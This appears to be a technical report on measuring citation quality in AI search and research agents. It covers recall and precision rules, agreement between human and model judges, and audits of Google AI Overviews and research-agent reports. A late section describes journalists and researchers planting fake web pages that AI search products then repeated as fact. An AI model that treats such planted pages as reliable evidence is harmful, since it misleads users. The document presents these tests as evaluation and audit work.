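In AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% of the errors came from the orchestrator, the lead agent that assembles the report. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were invented content. In the rest, the material it received supported the claim, but the citations were missing or incomplete. A second system, MS-Agent, sometimes cited its internal notes by number instead of citing the sources. The third system, TrajectoryKit, ran entirely on a small model, and 95% of its errors were invented content, often a precise statistic with a citation to a source that didn't contain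 it.

The 84.7% figure may overstate the orchestrator's share of AI-Q's errors. The trace works backward from the report and stops at the first fault it finds, so when a citation is missing from the report, it can miss a mistake in the underlying notes. It attributed only 14.8% of the errors in the final reports to the agents that wrote those notes. Those agents made mistakes at a high rate, but some of their notes probably never reached a report.

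In a test on 50 requests, two changes to AI-Q each raised the share of claims that their citations supported from about 65% to 70%, without lowering the quality of the reports. One change gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the notes, and the other told it not to use information without citations. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so these gains could be due to chance. The extracts also raised the share of citations that supported their claims from 87.6% to 94.1%. Extracts are probably the better change to try first, because they include conditions and exceptions that a note may leave out.

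## Scoring citations

The tests of AI-Q measured the share of claims supported by their citations, which is only part of what a scorer needs to know. A system can leave sentences without a good source, or it can attach sources that don't help. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines a measure for each fault. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a source that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they appear in. Neither measure shows whether the model drew on the source when it wrote the sentence.

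A citation counts towards precision if it fully supports its sentence. It also counts if it supports only part of the sentence, as long as the sentence's citations together support the whole sentence and no single citation does. For example, a sentence might name two health benefits of cycling, with one source for each. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but both help the reader check it.

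Here is how the two measures work on an answer with five sentences, each of which needs a source:

| Sentence | Citations | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two, each supporting half | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 2 | One good | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 3 | One bad | No | 0 of 1 |
| 4 | None | No | – |
| 5 | One good, one irrelevant | Yes | 1 of 2 |

Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. If the system deletes the bad citation, precision rises to 4/5, or 80%, while recall stays at 60%. If it also deletes the irrelevant one, precision reaches 100%, but sentences 3 and 4 still have no support. The two deletions also raise citation F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0.63 to 0.75, so a higher combined score doesn't mean that more sentences are supported either.

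Recall is also unreliable on its own. A system could raise it by citing every page it found after every sentence, or by deleting sentences 3 and 4. Only a measure like nugget recall would show the information lost by deleting them.

Systems with similar precision can have very different recall. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) lists two systems with precision of 71.7% and 69.8%. The first had recall of 71.7%, but the second had recall of 44.5% because it left many sentences uncited.

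Liu and colleagues had 34 people score answers from four search products in early 2023. Citation recall averaged 51.5% and citation precision 74.5%. One product, YouChat, had a recall of 11.1%, while the other three scored between 58.7% and 68.7%. These figures are out of date, but the definitions of recall and precision are still in use.

### How ALCE automated the scores

People took about four minutes to score each answer, which is too slow for a developer who wants to test every change. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) instead of people uses an entailment model, a program trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Its benchmark, ALCE, has 3,000 questions and allows up to three citations per sentence. Each citation leads to a 100-word passage, short enough for a person to check.

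For recall, the software joins all the passages cited in a sentence, and the entailment model checks whether the sentence follows from them. For precision, the model checks whether each cited passage supports the sentence alone, and whether the other cited passages support it without that one. A citation is irrelevant if the first check fails and the second passes. If the joined passages don't support the sentence, none of its citations count.

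This gives 60% and 67% for the five-sentence answer, the same as scoring by hand. But the two methods differ when citations that each support only part of a sentence overlap. Suppose one citation supports the first half of a sentence and two others both support the second half. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, all three count. ALCE counts both overlapping citations as irrelevant, because neither supports the whole sentence alone and the remaining citations still support it if either one is removed, even though removing both would leave the second half unsupported.

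A system can also get almost perfect citation scores in ALCE by copying the top search result and citing it, so Gao and colleagues score fluency and correctness as well. Liu and colleagues found something similar in a real product, Bing Chat. When they asked it whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it closely followed two web pages about biological evolution, giving an answer with good citations but on the wrong subject.

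ALCE's own results are also historical. On one set of questions, the 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 73.6% for recall and 72.5% for precision. Generating four answers and keeping the one with the highest automatically measured recall raised these scores to 84.8% and 81.6%. Developers can still use this method, but they should evaluate the system with a different checker, because the answers were selected for scoring well on the first one.

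### Rules that change the score

The five-sentence example assumes that every sentence needs a source. Liu and colleagues require one for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because readers differ in what they find obvious. They exempt questions to the user, commands, and statements about the system itself. ALCE counts every sentence, which penalises an honest decline. For example, the reply to the contractor begins by stating that the passages found give no figure. No single passage can support that statement, so counting it would give the two-sentence reply a recall of 50%. A scorer should categorise such sentences separately and check them against everything the search returned.

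Scorers also have to decide whether a citation at the end of a paragraph covers the sentences before it. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample answer about sport and society. Three consecutive sentences are about inclusion, but only the last has a citation. In all, four of the answer's 13 sentences have none. Recall can't exceed 69% if a citation covers only its own sentence, but it could reach 100% if a citation also covers the uncited sentences before it.

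Readers may well assume that a citation also covers the sentences before the one it follows, so the scorer can test it against those sentences and report that result separately. Software that records which words each citation covers, as Google's does, avoids this ambiguity.

Partial support is harder to score. In TREC's 2024 evaluation, full support earned 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Half a point seems fair when a source confirms most of a sentence but omits a minor detail. But an answer might say "Contractors get 60 working days of parental leave" and cite passage A, which confirms everything except "contractors", the one word that is wrong. A scorer might give that answer half a point even though it would badly mislead the reader. Splitting sentences into claims doesn't help here, because the error is in who the claim is about. The scorer should give no credit when the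 unsupported part is what the user asked about.

Combining sources is reasonable when each supports a different part of a sentence. It becomes risky when the sentence contains a conclusion that no source states, such as 60 days for contractors, inferred from passages A and B. A scorer who allows combinations should record which source supports each part and which inference connects them.

Some cited links won't open, so Liu and colleagues gave their annotators a separate option for paywalls and dead links. This kept annotators from having to guess whether those pages supported the sentences citing them. Suppose a system gives 100 citations, 15 of them don't open, and 68 of the other 85 support their sentences. Precision is 80% among the pages that opened and 68% among all citations. Reporting both figures takes no extra annotation, and it's useful because the first is a better guide to how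 well the model matches sources to sentences, while the second is closer to what a reader experiences.

### The TREC rules

Under TREC's 2026 rules, as Irankhah and colleagues describe them, each sentence can have up to three citations, with the strongest first. A sentence with no citations scores zero for recall. Listing a source that no sentence cites carries no penalty.

The limit prevents systems from citing everything. In 2024, systems could attach up to 20 passages to a sentence, but the organisers had the resources to judge only the first, so the order matters. The table shows the same five-sentence answer scored under three rules. Sentence 5 lists its good citation first. The last row uses a formula that Irankhah and colleagues wrote to approximate the 2026 scoring during development.

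| Rule | Recall | Precision | Precision without the bad citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: joint support counts in full | 60% | 67% | 80% |
| TREC 2024: first citation only, half credit for partial support | 50% | 62.5% | 83% |
| Irankhah and colleagues: all citations, half credit for partial support | 40% | 50% | 60% |

Putting the irrelevant citation first in sentence 5 would lower the TREC 2024 scores to 30% and 37.5%. The answer's text and sources are the same throughout, so a citation score means little unless the evaluator states the rule used to calculate it.

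Irankhah and colleagues also tested deleting citations, on a larger scale. They had GPT-4.1 mini check each citation and removed those it labelled as giving no support. On their development questions, precision rose from 0.725 to 0.926, while recall stayed at 0.731. In the reports they submitted, 1,948 of 8,003 sentences (24.3%) had no citation. They suggest rewriting a sentence when its citation fails, which would address the unsupported claim itself. Because they used a single model to judge support, the gain in precision may partly reflect that model's consistency with its own earlier judgements.

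### People, large models and small checkers

Human judgment is the usual standard, but people disagree too. Liu and colleagues had three people label the same 250 answers, and pairs of labellers agreed 82% of the time on whether a citation supported its sentence.

Thakur and colleagues had GPT-4o and trained assessors at NIST judge whether the first citation for each of 6,742 sentences gave full, partial or no support. Their labels matched in only 56% of cases. GPT-4o found no support in 18% of cases, compared with 35% for the assessors. If full support scores one point and partial support scores half, the citations average 64% by GPT-4o's labels and 53% by the assessors'. The two sets of labels still ranked the competing systems similarly, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79. GPT-4o was therefore more useful for comparing systems than for measuring how well any one of them cited.

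It is less clear whether GPT-4o or the assessors were right when they disagreed. Another person re-judged 537 disagreements without relying on either label. Where the assessors had worked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessors 31%. The assessors sometimes overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. One answer said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the assessor found no support for this even though the passage gave both ages. GPT-4o made other mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same, or missing a detail at the end of a sentence.

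On a separate set of questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that rise may come from assessors accepting the suggestion, so it isn't good evidence that GPT-4o had improved as a judge. On the disputed cases, Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the assessors, but agreement between two models is also weak evidence because they may make similar mistakes.

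More recent studies report higher agreement, often measured with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) used a judge model to compare medical claims with exact quotations. On 70 pairs, the model agreed with one person 91.4% of the time (kappa 0.86) and with another 88.6% of the time (kappa 0.81). The two people agreed with each other 91.4% of the time. In all 14 disagreements, the model rated the support lower than the person did. This judge was too strict, whereas GPT-4o had been generous. A quotation is also much easier to check than a long page.

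*Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 for a model that sorted citation failures into categories, using 200 samples per task and three people for each. For Chinese legal reports, *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports 0.82 when the judge and an expert had to choose the same label, and 0.87 when they only had to reach the same score. The second figure is higher because some labels earn the same score.

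A judge's high agreement on ordinary cases may not hold on difficult ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses beyond citations, found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies. But in one study, Claude Opus 4.6's kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when researchers altered the medical concepts it had to check. Tests of a citation judge should therefore include altered cases, such as an answer that cites the correct source but has one number changed.

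Zendel and colleagues had models choose the better of two reports, but separate citation checks revealed weaknesses that these comparisons had not. The results also depended heavily on which model was the judge. On the same 20 topics, their system won 17.5% of comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol as judge and 45.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

Small trained checkers are much cheaper. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) compared one of them, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, with larger models on 1,749 claims from 14 test sets. The researchers first checked the test sets for errors and found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%). In one ambiguous case, the claim depended on knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United, which the document didn't state.

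Correcting these labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the ranking. MiniCheck, a small model, fell from second to fifth of nine, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. With nine worked examples in its prompt, o1 scored 88.7 out of 100, compared with 81.2 for MiniCheck. The gap was widest on claims that required several steps of reasoning. On one set of these, o1 scored 75.1 and MiniCheck 59.3. On simpler claims, MiniCheck sometimes did as well as larger models. Training a small model on artificial examples of multi-step reasoning raised its overall score from 81.1 to 83.8.

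The cleaning may have favoured large models somewhat. Seo and colleagues inspected a label only if at least one of four large models labelled the claim differently, so mistakes that all four shared stayed in the test. They excluded those four from the ranking, but other models may label claims similarly. They also warn against applying the combined 16% to the original test sets, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the claims.

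Ambiguous cases limit what any judge can achieve. The two best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85.3% of the clear cases but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. Forcing each ambiguous case into "supported" or "unsupported" makes the score look more exact than it is. It is better to count these cases separately and report the score both with all of them treated as supported and with all of them treated as unsupported.

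### When the checker sees only part of the page

Even an accurate checker can reject a good citation if the text it receives leaves out the evidence, which happens easily with long documents. *ALiiCE* (2024) points out that the joined passages in ALCE can be too long for the entailment model. The software may then cut off the evidence. Irankhah and colleagues gave their checker at most 4,000 characters of each document.

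Suppose the leave policy is 12,000 characters long and states the 60 days near the end. A checker that reads only the first 4,000 characters will miss this and label the citation unsupported, even though a reader could find it in seconds by searching the page for "60".

A checker that reads only part of a source can greatly underestimate precision. Suppose 90 of a system's 100 citations are good, but the evidence for only 63 of them is in the part the checker reads. Measured precision is then 63% instead of 90%. If the system deletes every citation that failed, it loses 27 good ones along with the 10 bad ones. Measured precision rises to 100%, but if each sentence had one citation, true recall falls from 90% to 63%.

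Cutting a page short can also make a checker accept a citation it should reject. The opening of a policy might grant leave to "all staff", and a later paragraph might exclude contractors. A checker given only the opening would accept the page as support for the claim that contractors get leave.

Giving the checker the whole page solves this if it can read the page reliably. Otherwise, the software can divide the page into overlapping pieces, find the relevant ones, and check the claim against several of them together. Before trusting a low score, an evaluator should have a person check a sample of the rejected citations against the full pages.

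### A minimum protocol

For a company testing its own system, these steps are probably the least that will give a usable result:

1. Save each answer with its citations and the full text of every cited page, on the day the system produces it. Pages change, and a later check may test different text.
2. Before scoring, write down the rules for which sentences need a source, what each citation covers, partial support, combined sources and links that don't open.
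3. Draw a random sample of sentences that need a source, from as many different answers as possible, and check every citation in them.
4. Have two people label at least 100 of these sentences independently, without seeing a model's verdict. Let them mark a case as ambiguous, and discuss their disagreements afterwards.
5. If a judge model labels the rest, compare it with the people on those 100 sentences. Count how often it is too generous and how often too strict, because one agreement figure hides the difference.
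6. Report recall and precision together, with the number of uncited sentences, ambiguous cases and links that didn't open.

The number of sentences needed for a margin of m is about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m², where p is the expected score and the margin covers 95% of samples. For a margin of five percentage points, this gives 385 sentences if the score is near 50%, 246 if it is near 80%, and 139 if it is near 90%. An evaluator who doesn't know what score to expect should use 385. Precision is scored per citation, so it needs its own count. If the 385 sentences contain only 200 citations, the margin for precision could be about seven points.

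These figures assume that the sentences are independent. Sentences from one answer often share sources and mistakes, so ten sentences from one answer are less informative than one from each of ten answers. With ten sentences per answer and a modest correlation of 0.1 between sentences from the same answer, the evaluator would need about 730 sentences instead of 385. Comparing two systems also takes more sentences, about 770 independent ones from each for a five-point margin of error on the difference if both score near 50%.

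Labelling 385 sentences by hand is feasible. Liu and colleagues' annotators took about four minutes per answer, and the answers to one set of questions averaged 3.6 sentences. At that rate, one person would need about seven hours. If every sentence took about four minutes, as Seo and colleagues' difficult cases did, the work would take about 26 hours.

A judge model could label 10,000 sentences in less time, which would shrink the sampling margin to about one point. But if the model wrongly passes 10% of all sentences and makes no other errors, the score will be ten points too high however many sentences it labels.

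## Auditing public answer systems

A company testing its own system can save every passage the model received, but an outside auditor of a public product sees only the answer and its links. Both can change within hours, as they can in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above some search results. The auditor has to save them before they change, and published audits show that their figures depend heavily on how well the auditors did this.

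### How to run an audit

The auditor first has to choose questions. Benchmark questions come with correct answers to compare with, but few people ask questions like them. Real queries are more representative but rarely come with correct answers, so the auditor can usually check only whether the cited pages support the response. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used real searches that Google listed as trending in the United States, but half of them were about sport.

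Products also don't answer every query. Xu and colleagues made 55,393 searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, and Google showed an overview for 13.7% of them and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. An audit should report how often the product answers, because the other results describe only the queries it answered. One audit repeated searches until an overview appeared, which yields more data but includes overviews that someone who searched once would not have seen.

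Auditors should capture the answer from the screen that users see. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, avoided companies' developer interfaces because earlier research had found that they can return different responses. Xu and colleagues opened a fresh browser with no history or cookies for each search and clicked "Show more" to get the whole overview. All their searches came from Virginia, so their results may not apply to other countries. Auditors should record the time, the location, the product's settings and, if shown, the model version. Asking each question several times also helps, because Google can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same search seconds apart.

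The auditor should fetch the cited pages on the day the answer appears, or sooner if the pages change quickly. Xu and colleagues sometimes fetched pages hours or days after Google's overview appeared, and by then weather sites had replaced the temperatures and forecasts it had reported. In the climate category, which consisted mostly of weather searches, 48.2% of the claims matched the cited pages, compared with 89.0% overall. The overviews may well have been right when Google wrote them. For weather, prices and school closures, an auditor should save the pages within minutes or leave the questions out.

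Next, the auditor splits each answer into claims and compares them with the saved pages. When a claim isn't supported, it helps to record whether the sources contradict it or don't mention it. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but its sources described a flight around the Moon without entering orbit. Another listed Coachella tickets as available on a site called AXS, which none of its sources mentioned. The first kind of claim is more likely to be false, while the second may be true, but readers can't use the sources to check it.

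The auditor also has to decide which pages count as support for a claim. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, and the median overview cited eight. A reader who opens only the link beside a claim could therefore find less support than the study's figures suggest. The auditor also needs to count answers without citations separately, because citation precision does not cover them. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that 252 of 2,848 responses (8.8%) had no citations.

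After the company updates the product, the auditor should ask the same questions again and compare the answers question by question. The auditor should also use the same checker for both rounds, or run the new checker on the saved answers and pages from the first round. Otherwise, a stricter checker could make it look as if the product had become worse.

### Three audits from 2025

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a March 2025 test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked eight AI search products to identify news articles. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each product an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. An ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original among its first three results,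 so the task should have been easy.

The products answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. According to Futurism, the error rate was 37% for Perplexity, the best of the eight, and 94% for Grok 3. The products rarely declined, and some invented links or cited copies of an article on other sites.

Few users paste in an excerpt and ask where it came from, so these error rates don't show how often the products cite badly on ordinary questions. Some of the publishers had also asked search crawlers not to visit their sites. A product that respected this request might not have had access to the article, and should then have declined to answer. The test therefore measures failure to decline at least as much as it measures citation quality.

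*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used questions closer to ordinary research. Of its 303 questions, 168 were on debated issues, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields like medicine and meteorology. The researchers put all the questions to nine public systems, some of them ordinary AI search products and others research agents that write long reports. The results are as of 27 August 2025.

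The paper's summary gives a range of 40% to 80% for citation accuracy, its version of citation precision. GPT-5's research mode scored 79.1%, but its ordinary web search scored 31.4%, below that range. The paper also gives two figures for Gemini's research mode, 50.3% in the results table and 40.3% in the text.

There are other reasons to treat the exact figures with caution. The judge model's verdicts on support correlated with human verdicts at only 0.62. For Perplexity's research mode, the listed sources reportedly failed to support 97.5% of the relevant statements, yet 58.0% of its citations were accurate. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were on statements that the judge model classified as irrelevant to the question. The large gap between GPT-5's two modes is easier to believe than any single score, and it shows why an audit has to name the mode it tested.

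A third study, in *Nature Communications*, used a program called SourceCheckup to test medical answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports its finding that answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the model used retrieval.

### Oumi's audit of AI Overviews

Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, ran the best-known audit of AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times. The Times article also appeared in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi made 4,326 searches using questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA in October 2025, when Google answered the most complex questions with Gemini 2, and repeated them in February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3. The share of overviews with the right answer rose from 85% to 91%.

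The article also reports that links failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. In one incorrect answer, the overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. One of the answer's three links led to a Facebook post without the date, another to a travel blog that was vague about the date, and the third to a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A reader would have the same trouble confirming a correct answer from such links.

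Oumi's own account shows that the comparison of links is much smaller than the 4,326 searches suggest. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, bases it on the 158 questions for which Oumi could reliably collect the overview and its sources both times. The percentages are also shares of all 158 overviews, including the wrong ones:

| 158 matched questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
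|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Among the correct answers alone, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to 60%.

Even with only 158 questions, the rise of 19 points is probably too large to be chance, since its margin of error is about 11 points. Gemini 3 may have supported each claim less well, but longer overviews would have the same effect. Webb's figures can't rule out longer overviews, because he gives the number of claims only for a larger set of Gemini 3 overviews.

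Oumi judged support with its own checker, HallOumi++, which it had not released, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test. The company also had a commercial interest, because Webb's article promotes the technology behind the checker. Staff checked a sample of 25 correct overviews by hand and reported error rates of 0% and about 3% for the checker's two kinds of mistake, but the sample is too small to establish such low rates.

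The text that the checker received may matter more. Many links in AI Overviews lead to a particular extract on a page, and Oumi gave the checker only those extracts, so the checker could reject claims that the rest of the page supports. Oumi also left out any overview with a link for which it couldn't find an extract.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. It prefers a corrected version, made by its own researchers, with about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by at most about three percentage points, which is a fair answer to the first objection as far as accuracy is concerned. Mistakes in SimpleQA's answers also can't explain the high rate of unsupported claims, because Oumi checked the claims against the linked pages. But Webb has no good answer to the second objection,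 since SimpleQA consists of deliberately hard questions and Google may find better pages for common ones.

### One claim in nine

Xu and colleagues' use of trending searches partly answers that objection. They extracted 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews, and the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them. No source mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a source contradicted 2.7%, and sources conflicted on 1.4%.

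The rates of one in nine and 56% can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of claims and the second is a share of overviews. If each claim had a one-in-nine chance of failing, independently of the others, 56% of answers with seven claims would contain at least one failure. Xu and colleagues' overviews had about 13 claims each, and the same calculation predicts a failure in 78% of them. The actual share was 58.1%, because failures were concentrated in some overviews, including 64 in which no claim was supported.

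The two audits therefore agree quite closely about whole overviews. They disagree about single claims:

| | Oumi, Gemini 3 | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Hard factual questions | Trending searches |
| Overviews checked for support | 1,609 | 7,491 |
| Claims per overview | 3.0 | 13.1 |
| Text the checker received | Linked extracts | Full pages and linked extracts |
| Unsupported claims | 33% | 11.0% |
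| Overviews with at least one unsupported claim | 52% to 61% | 58.1% |

(Webb doesn't report how many of the incorrect overviews had an unsupported claim, so the first figure in the last row is a range.)

Oumi found unsupported claims three times as often as Xu and colleagues did, but its overviews contained less than a quarter as many claims. These differences happen to cancel out in the last row, so the match there is weak evidence that either audit is right. If claims in Oumi's overviews were unsupported at the rate Xu and colleagues found, only about 30% of those overviews would contain an unsupported claim.

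The harder questions and Oumi's use of extracts could each explain some of the gap. The studies may also have split text into claims differently. Running both checkers on the same overviews and the same full pages would show how much of the gap comes from the checking.

Xu and colleagues' 11.0% failure rate is probably too high as well. They didn't read pages on social media or video sites, which accounted for 14.2% of the citations. More than half of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the failure rate would fall to about 5.3%. Fetching pages late also added failures in some categories. Removing searches about topics such as school closures raised the share of supported claims in the jobs and education category from 76.9% to 87.7%.

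Two people reviewed 100 of the checker's verdicts, 20 for each of five labels, and agreed with 98. They found no mistakes among the 60 verdicts that counted as failures. But with only 20 verdicts per label, a label could have a true error rate of up to about 14% and still show no mistakes in the sample.

The program that split the overviews into claims missed about 17% of the facts. In the paper's example, about the 2026 NFL Draft, it extracted five channels and streaming services but missed ESPN. If the missed facts are unsupported as often as the others, the share of unsupported claims stays the same, but the share of overviews with at least one unsupported claim is higher than 58.1%.

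Support also varied by subject. Sources supported 94.8% of claims about health and 93.7% of claims about politics, the two best categories. The health figure is reassuring, since mistakes about health can be serious, but it comes from only 74 overviews, all from trending searches. Someone searching for a rare drug interaction may get a less reliable answer.

### Working links and unsupported claims in research reports

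For research agents, *Cited but Not Verified* compares 14 models, each given web search and told to write a report with citations. Researchers at PricewaterhouseCoopers, the accounting and consulting firm, checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the sentence. These are some of the results, published in May 2026:

| Model | Links that open | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
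|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

For all 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the share of supported claims ranged from 39% to 77%. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

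Newer versions of a model did not consistently cite better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22.6 points lower than Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11.1 points lower than GPT-5.2, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 6.9 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The scores may be lower than a person reading the full pages would give. The judge of relevance saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page. The researchers don't state whether the judge of support received the same shortened text, but if it did, it would have missed evidence further down. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a model that puts one link after a paragraph would fail on every sentence the linked page doesn't cover.

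The sample was also smaller than it seems. The paper describes 130 research questions, but each model seems to have been tested on only 30. The reported shares of questions for which a model produced a cited report, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are possible with 30 questions but not with 130. Thirty reports can contain hundreds of citations, but citations in the same report are not independent.

The researchers then varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make:

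| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4: supported claims | Claude Opus 4.6: supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At least 92% of links still opened and led to relevant pages at every limit. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they combine too many sources. This would fit the earlier finding that further searching makes models less likely to decline. In both cases, more material seems to make a model less careful about what the evidence establishes.

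The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each figure, but the percentages suggest that some of the samples were small. GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two calls matches 11 out of 14. Claude Opus 4.6's figures at 50 calls, 61.2% supported and 98.0% relevant, match 30 and 48 out of 49. If those are the real counts, the margin of error is about 21 points for GPT-5.4's 78.6% and 14 for Claude's 61.2%.

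Sampling error of that size can't explain GPT-5.4's fall from 79% to 17%. The model's lowest score still looks unusual, because it scored 47.7% in the main test, where the leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.6's first and last figures could differ by chance if its first sample was as small as GPT-5.4's, but the almost steady decline across seven limits makes chance a less likely explanation.

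It is less clear that additional searching causes the fall. A model that can search only twice may write a short report with simple claims, while one with 150 calls may attempt precise statistics that are harder to support. Longer research may also turn up longer source documents, and if the judge saw only the beginning of each page, it would miss more of the evidence. To separate these causes, an auditor could fix the length of the report and the claims it must cover, and have the judge read whole pages.

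The results give anyone building a research agent a good reason to test several search limits instead of choosing the highest one the budget allows. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between two calls and ten. But the study didn't measure how much of the needed information each report included, and a report based on two calls may leave out most of it.

### When the source itself is unreliable

A claim can pass every check for support and still be false. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist, showed this by publishing a blog post about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. The post described an invented championship in South Dakota and ranked him first. A day later, Google's AI-generated answer named him the leading competitor and mentioned his victory.

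Google's spokesperson said that its protections keep out the overwhelming majority of spam and that most such examples involve searches nobody would really make. The second claim is true of the hot dog example. But the trick probably worked because no other page covered the subject, and people do search for many subjects with the same gap, including small companies, local officials and rare illnesses.

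Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her colleagues ran a similar test with an invented eye condition, posting two fake papers about it online. The papers included thanks to Starfleet Academy and the statement "this entire paper is made up". According to ThePrint, by mid-April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing the condition as "relatively rare", Gemini was advising users to see an ophthalmologist, and Perplexity was giving its prevalence as one in 90,000. The test shows what can go wrong, but not how often it happens now, because those products have changed a great deal since then.

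AI-written pages are a more common concern. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They collected 26,266 cited pages, extracted the text of 19,154, and ran it through Pangram, which detects AI-written text. Pangram classified about 16% of these pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% among Copilot's sources, 14.7% among Gemini's, 9.4% among Perplexity's and 7.3% among ChatGPT's.

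The true share of AI-written pages may be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written content. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%. That estimate assumes that all 105 articles were AI-written, which Allaham and Diakopoulos couldn't confirm.

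An AI-written page that agrees with an answer may be weak evidence for it. If a model invents a figure, a website publishes it, and another model cites the website, the claim has a source even though nobody established that it was true. Both models may also have learned the same mistake in training. An AI-written page can still be right, and a person may have checked it carefully.

Blocking a few bad sites wouldn't solve this, because the 25 websites that the four products cited most often accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-written pages. The rest were spread over more than 1,700 other sites, so a system would have to assess each page when it retrieves it.

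Ratings of whole websites have a similar limitation. Xu and colleagues compared the sites that AI Overviews cited with the other results on the same page, using a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines ratings by experts and the public. The cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the full first page. But among searches where both had a score, the top result averaged 0.78 and the overview's sources 0.74. So whether the overviews used more credible sources than an ordinary search depends on how far down the page people read. The scores covered only 60% of the citations. Xu and colleagues also found little connection between how credible the sources were and how well they supported the claims.

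*When fluency outpaces provenance* suggests asking whether a source is adequate for the user's purpose, as well as whether it exists and supports the claim. For a medical answer, this includes checking the type of study, its date, the patients it covered and the institution behind it. An auditor can record these details for a sample of citations and have someone who knows the subject compare the claims with independent sources. This takes much longer than checking whether a source supports a claim, so it makes sense to start with claims that could cause serious harm and have only one source.

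Planting a false page directly tests whether a product recognises unreliable sources, but it can mislead other people. According to Smithsonian Magazine, some scientists cited the fake papers about the invented condition, apparently without reading them. Auditors can avoid this by asking about false claims that are already online, such as those in satirical articles or retracted papers, and checking whether the answer includes a warning.

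## Testing whether readers can and do check

Ordinary readers open very few of the links that an auditor would check. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed web browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, people clicked one of the overview's sources on about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

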